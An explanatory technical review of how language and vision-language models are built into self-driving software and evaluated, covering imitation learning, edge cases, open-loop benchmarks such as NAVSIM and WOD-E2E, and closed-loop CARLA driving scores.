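# Evaluating language models inside full self-driving systems, in normal driving and in edge cases

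## How language models are built into driving software, and what an edge case is

A self-driving car's driving stack is the full chain of software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. Researchers now build large language models, the kind used in chatbots, into this stack, usually in a version that also takes images (a vision-language model, or VLM). They hope that pretraining on huge amounts of text and pictures has given the model general knowledge that driving data lacks, and that this knowledge will help when something unusual happens on the road. They do much of the testing in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with towns, traffic and weather, where crashes cause no real injuries or damage.

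In one simple CARLA test of that hope, a car following its lane approaches a wall across the road with a full-size photograph of a road on it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) includes several such walls in a benchmark of situations absent from standard CARLA, and the four driving models it examines most closely all failed there. One of them, SimLingo, which has a language model at its core, correctly picked out a vehicle in the photograph and planned a path into the picture.

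If a later system stopped in front of the wall, that alone would be weak evidence that its language model helped. The car may have a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance and detects a flat surface regardless of the picture on it. Its makers may have trained it on walls, or it may stop for everything. To credit the language model, a test would have to show that the car drives well on the same street without the wall, that its training included nothing similar, and that it hits the wall when testers remove only the language model.

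### The driving stack and the imitation of an expert

The traditional driving stack has four modules. Perception finds the lanes, vehicles, people and signals around the car. Prediction estimates where moving vehicles and people will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into a steering angle, throttle and brake. Each module has a clear job, and engineers can inspect it when it fails. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains that the problems arise between modules. Perception may score well on detection metrics that matter little for planning, and the planner cannot recover information that perception has discarded. For example, if perception reports a clear road where there is a wall, the planner cannot correct the error.

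End-to-end driving replaces the separately designed modules with one system trained as a whole to drive well. Many end-to-end systems still compute a top-down map or a list of objects before producing their output, but Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because training shapes those intermediate steps to serve the final plan. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, while Waymo says that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale of its robotaxi service.

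Most end-to-end drivers learn by imitation. Researchers record an expert driving, and for every recorded moment they adjust the network until its output comes close to what the expert did. In the CARLA simulator, the expert is usually a program with full access to the simulator's state. A widely used one, PDM-Lite, searches the lane map for a route, reads the exact position and speed of every other vehicle from the simulator, and brakes when it forecasts a collision. The network being trained, called the student, gets only camera images and sometimes LiDAR.

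That difference in knowledge harms the student's training. When the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student learns to brake on a road that looks empty. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) restricted the expert to things that the student's sensors could pick up, made it more cautious where perception is hard, and collected the same amount of data again. Retraining the same student network on the new drives raised its driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of routes about two kilometres long. (The driving score, CARLA's main metric, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, on a scale up to 100.) The expert drove no better than before, and no language model was involved. When a new language-based driver is introduced with a new dataset, a gain of that size could therefore come from the dataset alone.

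Imitation's second weakness is that the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because a good expert seldom drifts out of its lane. A small mistake by the student puts the car in a situation that was rare in training, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the field's history to attempts to fix this, for instance by adding artificial disturbances to the recordings. The student also lacks examples to imitate when the car does nothing wrong but encounters something on the road that the expert never met.

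### The language model as a slow adviser

A language model's response time limits what it can do in a car. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) puts the control cycle of a self-driving car at roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, and a single run of a text-generating vision-language model on typical onboard hardware at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 28 metres in two seconds. One answer is to leave the driving to a fast conventional system and call the language model only occasionally.

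Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *LeAD*, which is unrelated to the LEAD expert above. An end-to-end network takes a front-camera frame, two side views and a LiDAR scan, and outputs a list of detected objects and a row of waypoints, the points the car should pass through next. A rule-based controller follows the waypoints and keeps a safe distance. On most frames, the language model does not run.

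The language model, GPT-4o-mini, runs when the car gets stuck. If the fast system cannot resolve a scene, the controller stops the car, and after a set waiting time the software describes the scene in words. The description covers whether the car is in a lane or a junction, which neighbouring lanes are open, and what the signals show. It also gives each object's type, position relative to the car, and heading, rounded to one of eight compass directions. Zhang and colleagues use approximate values because language models handle exact coordinates badly. The model then predicts in text which lanes the other road users will occupy, considers a fixed list of actions (hold, change lane left, drive at 5 m/s), and picks one. Each action has a preset steering curve, speed and duration, and a second, more permissive safety controller carries out the chosen one.

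The language model in this design receives a verbal summary of what the perception network detected, not the image itself. If the network had missed the printed wall, the car would not have stopped, the timer for its wait would not have started, and the language model would not have been consulted. The model's knowledge can help when the car has perceived a scene correctly but cannot work out what to do, such as when a delivery van is parked across the lane.

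Other designs differ mainly in when they call the language model. Early ones ran it at every driving step, and some later ones ran it on a fixed schedule. *AdaDrive* (late 2025) argues that a fixed schedule can miss dangerous moments and waste computation on empty roads, so its system learns when to call the model. Industry also combines fast and slow components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, alongside a slower vision-language model for scenes that need more interpretation.

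### The language model as a reader of passenger instructions

*LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a language model makes the decisions and the existing perception and control modules stay as they are. Its example is a passenger who says "I do not want my friends to wait for me", an order that a conventional planner has no input for. Perception processes the camera frame as usual, and another component describes the result in sentences, for example that there is a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The language model receives these sentences along with the passenger's words, standing rules about traffic and safety, and a record of the passenger's earlier trips. It returns a short program, which the car's software executes, and an explanation of the program. For "hurry", the program might raise the target speed.

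In this role the passenger supplies part of the knowledge. If someone shouts "stop" in front of the printed wall and the car stops, the passenger has solved the problem, and the car hasn't shown that it understands walls. One obeyed instruction is weak evidence even that the car follows instructions. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that at a junction where left and straight ahead are both safe, a car that always turns left will carry out every request to turn left. A test therefore has to start the car from the same position twice, asking it to turn left once and to go straight once.

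### The language model as the backbone of the driver

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, gives the language model the largest role. The language model takes in camera images and outputs driving actions, often with text. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* contains images, text and the state of the car. *F* is the backbone, the pretrained model underlying the system, and *H* is the action head, which converts the backbone's internal numbers into an action *a*, such as a series of waypoints or a steering angle.

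Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed SimLingo, a VLA, at the driving company Wayve. It is worth knowing in detail because its design is simple and other researchers test it often. Its small backbone consists of an image encoder with about 300 million parameters and a language model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, with about half a billion. It uses one front-facing camera and no LiDAR.

The software cuts each frame into two tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, the size on which the encoder was pretrained. Using two tiles keeps enough pixels for a distant traffic light to be visible. The encoder turns each tile into 256 tokens, the units a language model processes, so each frame becomes 512 tokens. The prompt contains these tokens, then the current speed in ordinary text, then the route, given either as the next two GPS points to pass or as a command such as "turn left". It ends with a question about what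 the car should do next.

SimLingo's language model first generates a commentary, token by token, stating what the car should do and why. The model then runs once more with the commentary in its input and outputs two sequences of points together. The path waypoints lie one metre apart and trace where the car should go, regardless of when. The speed waypoints mark where the car should be every quarter of a second, so neighbouring points two metres apart mean 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h. The software derives a target angle from the path waypoints and a target speed from the speed waypoints. Two PID controllers, standard feedback rules that correct an error according to its size, its running total and its rate of change, turn those targets into steering and acceleration.

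The driver outputs two rows because it steered badly with timed points alone, especially in turns and around obstacles. When the car stands still, its timed points all fall on one spot and don't show direction, but the path still does. In a smaller version of the driver without any language ability, switching from timed points alone to both rows raised the driving score by about 40 percent.

SimLingo learned to drive from 3.1 million frames recorded from PDM-Lite, and the commentary it trained on was also written by a program. Renz and colleagues generated the sentences automatically, using the simulator's hidden data and PDM-Lite's rules to identify which object PDM-Lite was reacting to and whether it had shifted its path to get around something. SimLingo's commentary therefore imitates machine-written explanations of standard CARLA situations. The training commentary includes no sentence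 about a photograph on a wall, so if SimLingo ever produced one, it would have to come from the backbone's pretraining, which is the contribution people hope for. The order of the steps allows the commentary to influence the waypoints but does not ensure that it does, and Renz and colleagues found no statistically significant driving gain from it.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo also generates reasoning text before planning the car's motion, but it uses a different output head. Its backbone takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then writes what NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, which links the driving decision to its causes in the scene. A separate network then starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), every layer of that network draws on the backbone's stored internal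 state, which covers both the images and the reasoning text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents the design as a way to improve driving, particularly in rare and dangerous situations.

### What counts as an edge case

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention for the car to handle it reasonably and safely. An event that happens once in a million kilometres would surprise most human drivers, but a fleet that covers ten million kilometres a day would meet it ten times. There is no agreed threshold for how rare an event must be, because that depends on the car, where it operates and what the regulator demands.

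Some engineers distinguish edge cases from corner cases. Rahmani and colleagues use "edge case" for a situation where one condition is extreme, such as very low visibility, and "corner case" for a combination of conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking ahead. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) cites a different usage, in which edge cases are only those corner cases that are both uncommon and novel. Many papers treat the terms as synonyms. All these usages relate to the long tail of driving situations, in which a few situations make up most driving and a very large number of others each hardly ever occur.

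In machine learning, a scene is "out-of-distribution" for a particular model if its kind of scenario, object or layout differs from those in the model's training data. Otherwise, it is in-distribution. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) distinguishes a new object in a scene of familiar appearance from a change that affects the whole sensor picture while its contents stay familiar, as fog might do. The printed wall is a new object, but it fits that category imperfectly because it looks like what is most familiar from a driving model's training data.

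Danger and novelty are separate properties of a driving scene, and test results are hard to interpret unless evaluators distinguish them. A jaywalker is dangerous, but CARLA stages jaywalkers repeatedly, including in SimLingo's training routes, so a model that brakes for one may only be repeating what it learned in training. A traffic cone in the next lane is harmless, and the right response is to drive on. But if every cone in the training data was followed by a lane change, a cone that requires no response is new to the model. Gerstenecker and colleagues built scenes of this kind, and one planner, PlanT 2.0, swerved around a construction site in an adjacent lane as though it blocked the planner's own lane.

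Under Rahmani and colleagues' definition, an odd object far from the drivable area is an anomaly rather than an edge case, because it presents no challenge. This is right for a competent driver, but the object does become a challenge for a driving model that has learned the wrong response to it. Nobody can tell from the scene alone whether a model has done so.

The loose use of "edge case" affects how one reads a benchmark. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, is now the default closed-loop test for end-to-end driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes each route as built around "one edge-case scenario", while Gerstenecker and colleagues object that the prominent CARLA benchmarks usually test models on the same scenarios they trained on. Both descriptions can be true, because a scenario that is hazardous and rare on real roads can be routine for the model. For a question about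 general knowledge, the relevant edge case is a rare or unusual situation that the system must handle and that its training data covers poorly or not at all. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank, 2025) similarly calls a scenario rare only relative to a stated reference set, so the same situation can be an edge case for one system and not for another.

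### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded or fixed inputs, and its output never affects what it receives next. The usual score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of the model's planned trajectory and the recorded one, so lower is better. Such tests are inexpensive and anyone can repeat them exactly, but a dangerous plan can score better than a safe one. Suppose the recorded driver stops two metres short of a wall and the test compares six points. A plan that matches the first four points, overshoots the fifth by one metre and overshoots the sixth by three ends inside the wall, with an ADE of 0.67 metres. A plan that stays one metre behind the recording throughout stops safely but has a higher ADE of 1.0 metres.

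In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the car and so change the next frame. If the car drifts slightly to the left, the drift appears in the next image, and the model either corrects it or lets it grow. An open-loop test lacks this feedback, so it cannot measure how errors accumulate, how the model interacts with other road users, or how well it recovers, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Imitation learning is weak in these areas. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) credits Dauner and colleagues with first showing systematically that open-loop trajectory scores fail to predict closed-loop driving. It also mentions later work showing how easily a model can game such scores.

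Closed-loop testing relies on simulated images that differ from real ones, takes a lot of computing power, and gives results that vary by chance from run to run. NAVSIM is a benchmark that falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It uses real recordings and scores a plan for safety and progress, but the surrounding traffic does not react to the car.

### Keeping the comparisons apart

These tests all produce comparisons, and three kinds are easy to confuse. Comparing normal with unusual scenarios measures how much performance one system loses when the situation changes. Gerstenecker and colleagues do this with pairs of routes that share a location and traffic and differ only in the unusual element, such as the wall. A small loss means that the system copes with the change, but it doesn't show which part of the system is responsible.

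Comparing two systems shows which one drives better. SimLingo and a LiDAR-based rival differ in sensors, network, training data and controllers as well as in language, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to language alone.

Only a comparison of the same system with and without language tests the language component itself. Researchers call this an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and holds the rest fixed. "Without language" can mean several things. Guan and colleagues ask for separate ablations of language used during training, language used while the car drives, and language used only to explain. This distinction matters because some of the systems that Guo and Su review use a language model in training but not in the car. In SimLingo, an engineer can turn off the commentary by changing the prompt, but a pretrained language model still produces the waypoints.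 An unchanged score would then be evidence that the commentary doesn't improve driving, but it wouldn't test the value of the pretrained model.

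## Tests in which the model does not control the car

Researchers can test a language model on driving without letting it control a car. They can show it an image from a car's camera, ask a question about the image and grade the answer. They can also give a complete driving model a few seconds of a recorded drive, have it plan the next few seconds and score the plan. Both are open-loop tests, and both can use real images, including images of events too dangerous to stage.

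### Questions about road scenes

*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CODA-LM, a test built from 9,768 real road scenes that contain unfamiliar kinds of objects or strange examples of familiar ones. In separate tasks, the model describes everything on the road that should affect the car and explains why, does the same for one object inside a red rectangle, and gives driving advice. OpenAI's GPT-4V drafted the reference answers, and human annotators corrected them.

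Free-text answers are hard to grade. Chen and colleagues had a text-only GPT-4 mark each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer, and people then checked the marks. A judge model that could also see the image agreed with human graders about 70 percent of the time, less often than the text-only judge did.

On the 500 test scenes, with scores rescaled to 100, GPT-4V scored 57.5 for general description and 63.3 for advice, while Google's Gemini Pro scored 25.2 and 27.4. GPT-4V drafted the references, which may have helped it. Chen and colleagues' own model, CODA-VLM, beat GPT-4V at describing the marked object, by 77.7 to 56.3, but only after training on the other 9,268 scenes, which made unusual objects more familiar to it. CODA-LM also has no matching set of ordinary scenes, so it can't be used to measure how much worse a model does when a scene is unusual.

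Questions with fixed answers need no judge. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, wrote 12,000 of them for VLADBench, using about 5,000 scenes that they picked by hand from twelve public datasets. The questions cover five domains:

- traffic rules and signals
- recognition of objects and conditions
- relations between road elements, such as which light governs which lane
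- the behaviour and intentions of other road users
- the car's own decisions

These domains contain 29 tasks. Most questions offer four to ten options, and the wrong options are correct answers to other questions in the same task, so they sound plausible.

The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 58.0, and GPT-4o scored 56.0. On most tasks, a fifth of the score is for following the answer format, so a model that followed the format but got every answer wrong would still score 20 on those tasks. GPT-4o scored 69 on signs and signals but only 48 on choosing a manoeuvre.

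Those models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but one comparison in the results is still useful. A general model with four billion parameters scored 45.0, and a version fine-tuned on a well-known set of driving questions scored 44.9. The fine-tuned version did better on signs and signals (55, up from 49) but much worse at relating lanes to one another (19, down from 38) and at choosing a manoeuvre (37, down from 48). When Li and colleagues trained the same base model on a broad mixture of driving and general questions, it scored 57.4. Fine-tuning on narrow driving data can therefore erode the general knowledge that is the reason for putting a language model in a car.

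Other tests resemble a driving theory exam. Li and colleagues mention one, IDKB, which takes its questions from driving handbooks. A good score shows that a model knows the rules, but not that it can drive.

### Answers without the picture

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models for this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 question-answer pairs. In one condition, they replaced every image with a black one. On multiple-choice questions about how a nearby object was moving, GPT-4o got 59.0 percent right with the original images and 59.5 percent with the black ones. Random guessing among the three options would give about 33 percent, and people who saw the original images got 93.3 percent. Qwen2-VL-72B, by contrast, fell from 60.0 to 23.5 percent when the images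 were replaced.

A model could guess which way a car was likely to be moving from the questions, which named the camera and the object's position in the image. The answers in the underlying dataset were also unbalanced. "Going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6 percent of questions about the test car's own movement, so Xie and colleagues had to rebalance the set before using it.

Open-ended questions made it even harder to tell whether a model was using the images. A GPT-3.5 judge with a detailed rubric gave GPT-4o's planning answers 75.8 points with images and 73.2 without. The broad knowledge that makes language models attractive for driving also lets them give plausible answers without seeing the scene, because advice to keep a safe distance and watch for pedestrians is sensible on almost any street.

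Xie and colleagues also degraded the images with fog, darkness, camera faults and twelve other corruptions. People's accuracy dropped sharply, while most models' accuracy barely moved. That stability is weak evidence of robustness, because when the question mentioned the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 types, by roughly 4 to 14 points. Some models then also replied that the image did not allow an answer, which they had not done before.

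CODA-LM's scores for advice are hard to interpret without a similar control that uses black images. A generic answer should not score very well, though, because the rubric includes specificity as a criterion for advice and deducts points from descriptions that mention objects not in the reference.

### Distance from the recorded path

Trajectory tests come closer to driving because the model has to output a plan. The usual measure, average displacement error (ADE), treats the recorded driver's path as the only right one.

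Suppose a car travels at 40 km/h in the middle lane of three, each 3 metres wide. Another car has broken down 35 metres ahead in the same lane, and both outer lanes are empty. The recorded driver moves to the left lane and is 0, 1.5, 3, 3 and 3 metres to the left of the original line after one, two, three, four and five seconds. A model that plans to pass on the right, at the same speed and just as safely, is 0, 3, 6, 6 and 6 metres from the recorded positions, so its ADE is 4.2 metres. A model that plans to drive straight into the broken-down car is 0, 1.5, 3, 3 and 3 metres away, so its ADE is 2.1 metres, half that of the safe plan.

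Adding more recordings does not fix this. If half of all drivers pass on the left and half on the right, a model that always picks the left has an ADE of 0 half the time and 4.2 metres the other half. Its average is 2.1 metres, the same as for the model that always crashes. If the distances are squared, as is common in training, the model that always crashes has the lower average error. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models which generate a path point by point tend to average different paths in this way, for instance by choosing a path between turning left and going straight at a junction.

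A model can also get a low error without using camera images, because a car that has driven straight at a steady speed for four seconds will usually continue to do so. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple extrapolation from the car's past motion alone performed strongly on nuScenes, long a standard dataset for these tests.

Small models without language can compete on average displacement error (ADE). *AutoE2E* (2026) compares eight driving models on 202 recorded moments. Its own language-free model had the lowest ADE over one, two and three seconds, while Qwen-Drive-1.0, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters, had the lowest over five. A larger model's understanding of the scene may help over the longer horizon, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show it.

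### Simulating four seconds of the plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test that scores what would happen if the car followed the plan. The model receives a moment from a real drive and plans the next four seconds. A standard controller then steers a simple mathematical model of the car along the plan, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model plans only once. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the scoring formula of the first version:

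PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the plan avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, TTC measures the time margin before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, the plan that drives into the broken-down car gets zero. A plan that passes on the right with an EP of 0.8 and full marks on the other measures gets (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92, whichever side the recorded driver chose.

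NAVSIM was also meant to remove the advantage of extrapolation. *FlowR2A* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps scenes in which the car's past motion does not determine what it should do next. Some of the advantage remains. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists a score of 65.6 out of 100 for a small network that receives only the car's own state, compared with 83.4 for UniAD, a well-known camera-based system, and 94.8 for the human drivers.

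Many models now score near the top of that scale. *DriveZero* (2026) presents what it calls the first end-to-end model to outscore the human drivers. The model scored higher because it got further along the route in four seconds (its progress score was 92.5, and the human drivers' was 87.5), which is weak evidence that it drives better.

NAVSIM's second version adds a partial test of recovery. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), it includes synthetic images from positions the car might reach a few seconds later, after the first plan. The model plans again from these images, and the positions nearest to where its first plan ended count most. Scores drop considerably in this second stage. For example, RAP (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a planner that has no language model and was trained partly on simple computer-drawn scenes, had a no-collision score of 97.1 in the first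 stage and 83.2 in the second. The synthetic images may explain part of the drop, but the planner is clearly less reliable from these later positions than from the recorded one.

### Human ratings of rare events

Xu and colleagues, at Waymo, argue that NAVSIM's score works poorly in the situations where general knowledge should matter. The score's collision check needs the exact position of every obstacle, which is hard to specify for a flock of birds. The score also penalises leaving the road, even when swerving off it briefly avoids a crash.

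The WOD-E2E dataset contains 4,021 real driving segments, each 20 seconds long, with events such as debris on the road or cyclists losing control. Automated rules and a language model selected 0.1 percent of 6.4 million miles of driving, and reviewers kept about 30 percent of that selection, or 0.03 percent of the total. The model being tested receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a command such as "go left", and plans the next five seconds of driving.

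For each segment, raters choose three different trajectories from a set of computer-generated candidates. Each starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two for a major fault, such as a safety violation or a late reaction, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking. A model's plan then gets a rater feedback score (RFS) according to how closely it matches a rated trajectory. With *s* as the rating, the formula is

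score = *s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0)

where *d* is the plan's distance from the rated trajectory divided by a tolerance. Xu and colleagues calculate *d* separately for the forward and sideways directions and use the larger value. At 40 km/h or more, the sideways tolerance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five, and the forward tolerance is four times as large. They take the best match among the three trajectories and average the results at three and five seconds. As Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* specifies, a plan far from all three still gets 4.

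Suppose raters give 10 to passing the broken-down car on the left, 9 to passing on the right and 6 to braking hard. The model that passes on the right gets 9, and the model that hits the car gets 4. These scores rank the two models correctly, which ADE did not, although the crash still gets half as many points as an adequate plan rated 8.

Past motion can still give the model some help in this test, because Xu and colleagues tell labellers to choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to respond. The recent motion given to the model may therefore include the start of the right manoeuvre.

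Language-based systems do well on this test, but so do others. The table combines hidden-test scores from Xu and colleagues with those collected by Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*

| System | Built on a language model? | RFS |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with added controller | Yes | 8.135 |
| RAP | No | 8.043 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.779 |
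| HMVLM | Yes | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 |

RAP led the public leaderboard in September 2025. In October 2026, Seo and Joa set a new record among published methods with NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and a small controller that adjusts how strongly the model's reasoning text influences its path. Their system scored 0.09 points higher than RAP. On separate validation frames, the controller alone added 0.07 points. *SWIFT* (2026), which combines planning with a model of how the scene will change, scored 8.005 in November.

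The language-based entries' scores vary more among themselves than the best of them differs from RAP's. Poutine, HMVLM and AutoVLA all use versions of Qwen2.5 and write out their reasoning before planning, yet Poutine scores 0.43 higher than AutoVLA. They differ in their training data and in their use of reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good output. Poutine's reward was the RFS itself, AutoVLA's was based on ADE, and HMVLM had no such stage. Xu and colleagues credit much of Poutine's gain to a reward that matched the test.

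The Spotlight category consists of difficult scenes that Waymo selected by hand after searching for rare objects. If general knowledge helps a model drive in unfamiliar scenes, language-based entries should lose fewer points on Spotlight than other entries. In the leaderboard results that Feng and colleagues list, Poutine, which is language-based, falls from 7.99 overall to 6.89 on Spotlight, while RAP, which is not, falls from 8.04 to 7.20. These results show no sign of such a benefit, though two systems are too few to settle the question.

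### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

The strongest evidence against displacement error comes from models that plan without camera images. AD-MLP, for example, is a small network that plans from the car's own motion. Methods of this kind did well on nuScenes, but AD-MLP completed none of the 220 routes successfully on Bench2Drive, where the model drives in the CARLA simulator. Small errors that barely affect the score on a recording could accumulate there.

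NAVSIM's score is a better guide to closed-loop driving than displacement error, but a method can score near human level on NAVSIM's four-second plans and still fail most of Bench2Drive's short routes. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* describes a planner that scores 90.5 on NAVSIM, not far below the human drivers, while the same method succeeds on 31 percent of Bench2Drive routes. The two tests use different images and scenarios, so these numbers don't measure how much performance falls when the planner controls the car.

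Seo and Joa tested Alpamayo 1.5 both with and without control of the car in Alpasim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and redraws the camera view from wherever the car goes. When the model did not control the car, hiding its reasoning text from the part that plans the path improved its displacement score against the recorded drives by 3.3 percent. When the model drove, hiding the text reduced the number of scenes it passed from 252 to 243 of 300 and raised at-fault collisions from 13 to 21. They ran each scene only once, so chance could account for some of the difference. Still, displacement alone would have suggested that the reasoning text made the driving worse. The two measures agreed on the controller that Seo and Joa added, which had the best result on both and passed 262 scenes.

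RFS, which is based on human ratings, may predict driving performance better than ADE does. In a supplement to the conference version of *WOD-E2E* (2026), the Waymo researchers made a simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it. They compared the trajectories on collisions, progress and similar measures. The trajectory with the best RFS was also the best on these measures 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for ADE. This supports the raters' judgment of individual plans. It is weaker evidence of a driving model's ability to recover from its own errors, because the car followed fixed trajectories instead of being driven by a model.

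RAP provides some evidence that open-loop and closed-loop rankings can agree, at least for a method whose training includes practice at returning to the path. Feng and colleagues reported that their method ranked first on NAVSIM and WOD-E2E and also on closed-loop Bench2Drive, although they used a much smaller version of the network for Bench2Drive.

Defenders of open-loop tests do not claim that these tests replace driving. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop design because realistic simulation of camera images was too expensive, and they acknowledge the design's limitation. It let them test models on thousands of real events that a simulator's designers might never have thought to build. *BLUE* (2026) similarly uses NAVSIM for its real images, alongside three CARLA benchmarks that supply the long interactions and accumulating errors NAVSIM lacks. Reconstructions of real drives, like those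 in Alpasim, could eventually combine the strengths of both. For now, Feng and colleagues describe them as slow and costly to produce, with visual faults when the car strays far from the recorded path.

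## Driving whole routes in the CARLA simulator

CARLA renders its whole world, so the camera view stays consistent wherever the car goes, including onto the pavement or into the oncoming lane. The images look less real than footage of real streets, but the test covers the entire driving stack.

### How a test runs

A test needs a map, which CARLA calls a town, and a route across it. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition on this simulator, places the car at a starting point and gives it directions to its destination as GPS-style points or simple commands, such as turning left at the next junction. Neighbouring points can be hundreds of metres apart, so the car can't steer by them alone. Along the way, the software triggers scripted hazards called scenarios, such as a parked car's door opening into the lane or a crossing vehicle running a red light. The car also shares the road with other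 traffic, in conditions that range from clear daylight to fog, rain and night.

CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* allows up to eight cameras, two LiDARs and four radars, and bans any use of the simulator's hidden data. At each step the driver receives sensor readings and returns steering, throttle and brake. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CARLA in steps of 0.05 seconds and used synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driver's answer before advancing time.

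Language models benefit from the simulator waiting for each decision. Huang and colleagues measured a median of 521 milliseconds for one SimLingo decision on a fast graphics card. That delay doesn't lower the CARLA score, so a good score is no evidence that a model is fast enough for the road.

The software logs each infraction and its position. Some events end the route immediately, such as straying more than 30 metres from it or being blocked for 180 seconds. In the leaderboard's sample log, the car ran a red light on a 531-metre route, then left the route after completing 25.4 percent of it.

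*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that appears only when the model controls the car. The driving model, TransFuser++, uses a camera and LiDAR but no language model. At a construction site, it correctly waited for a gap in the oncoming traffic and pulled out around the cones. Once the cones had left the camera image, even though the LiDAR could still detect them, it planned to stay in the oncoming lane, where it often hit another vehicle.

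### The driving score

The driving score (DS) of a route is *R* × *P*. *R* is the percentage of the route that the car completed, and *P* is a penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The final score is the mean over all routes. In Leaderboard 2.0, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a factor:

*P* = *p*₁^*n*₁ × *p*₂^*n*₂ × …

Here *p* is the factor for one type of infraction and *n* is how often it happened. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The factor for hitting a vehicle is 0.6 whether the collision is a scrape or a head-on crash.

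Version 2.1, which the organisers announced for March 2025, uses a different formula. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives it as

*P* = 1 / (1 + *c*₁*n*₁ + *c*₂*n*₂ + …)

with a coefficient *c* for each type of infraction. The same car would now get 100 / (1 + 0.7 + 0.4), or about 48.

| Infraction | Factor *p* in 2.0 | Coefficient *c* in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
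| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Staying stuck in a scenario for four minutes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | down to 0.70 | up to 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The software checks for slow driving at every quarter of the route. Distance that the car covers off the road earns no credit.

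### Why it paid to stop early

The organisers changed the formula because the old one rewarded cars for giving up. Suppose a driver hits one vehicle every 2 km on a 10 km route. If the penalty builds up evenly with distance, the score after *d* kilometres is

score = 100 × (*d* / 10) × 0.6^(*d* / 2)

A driver that finishes the route has five collisions and scores 7.8. The score peaks at *d* = −2 / ln 0.6, or about 3.9 km, because beyond that point the penalties lower the score more than the extra distance raises it. A driver that stops there scores 14.4, nearly twice as much, without driving any better.

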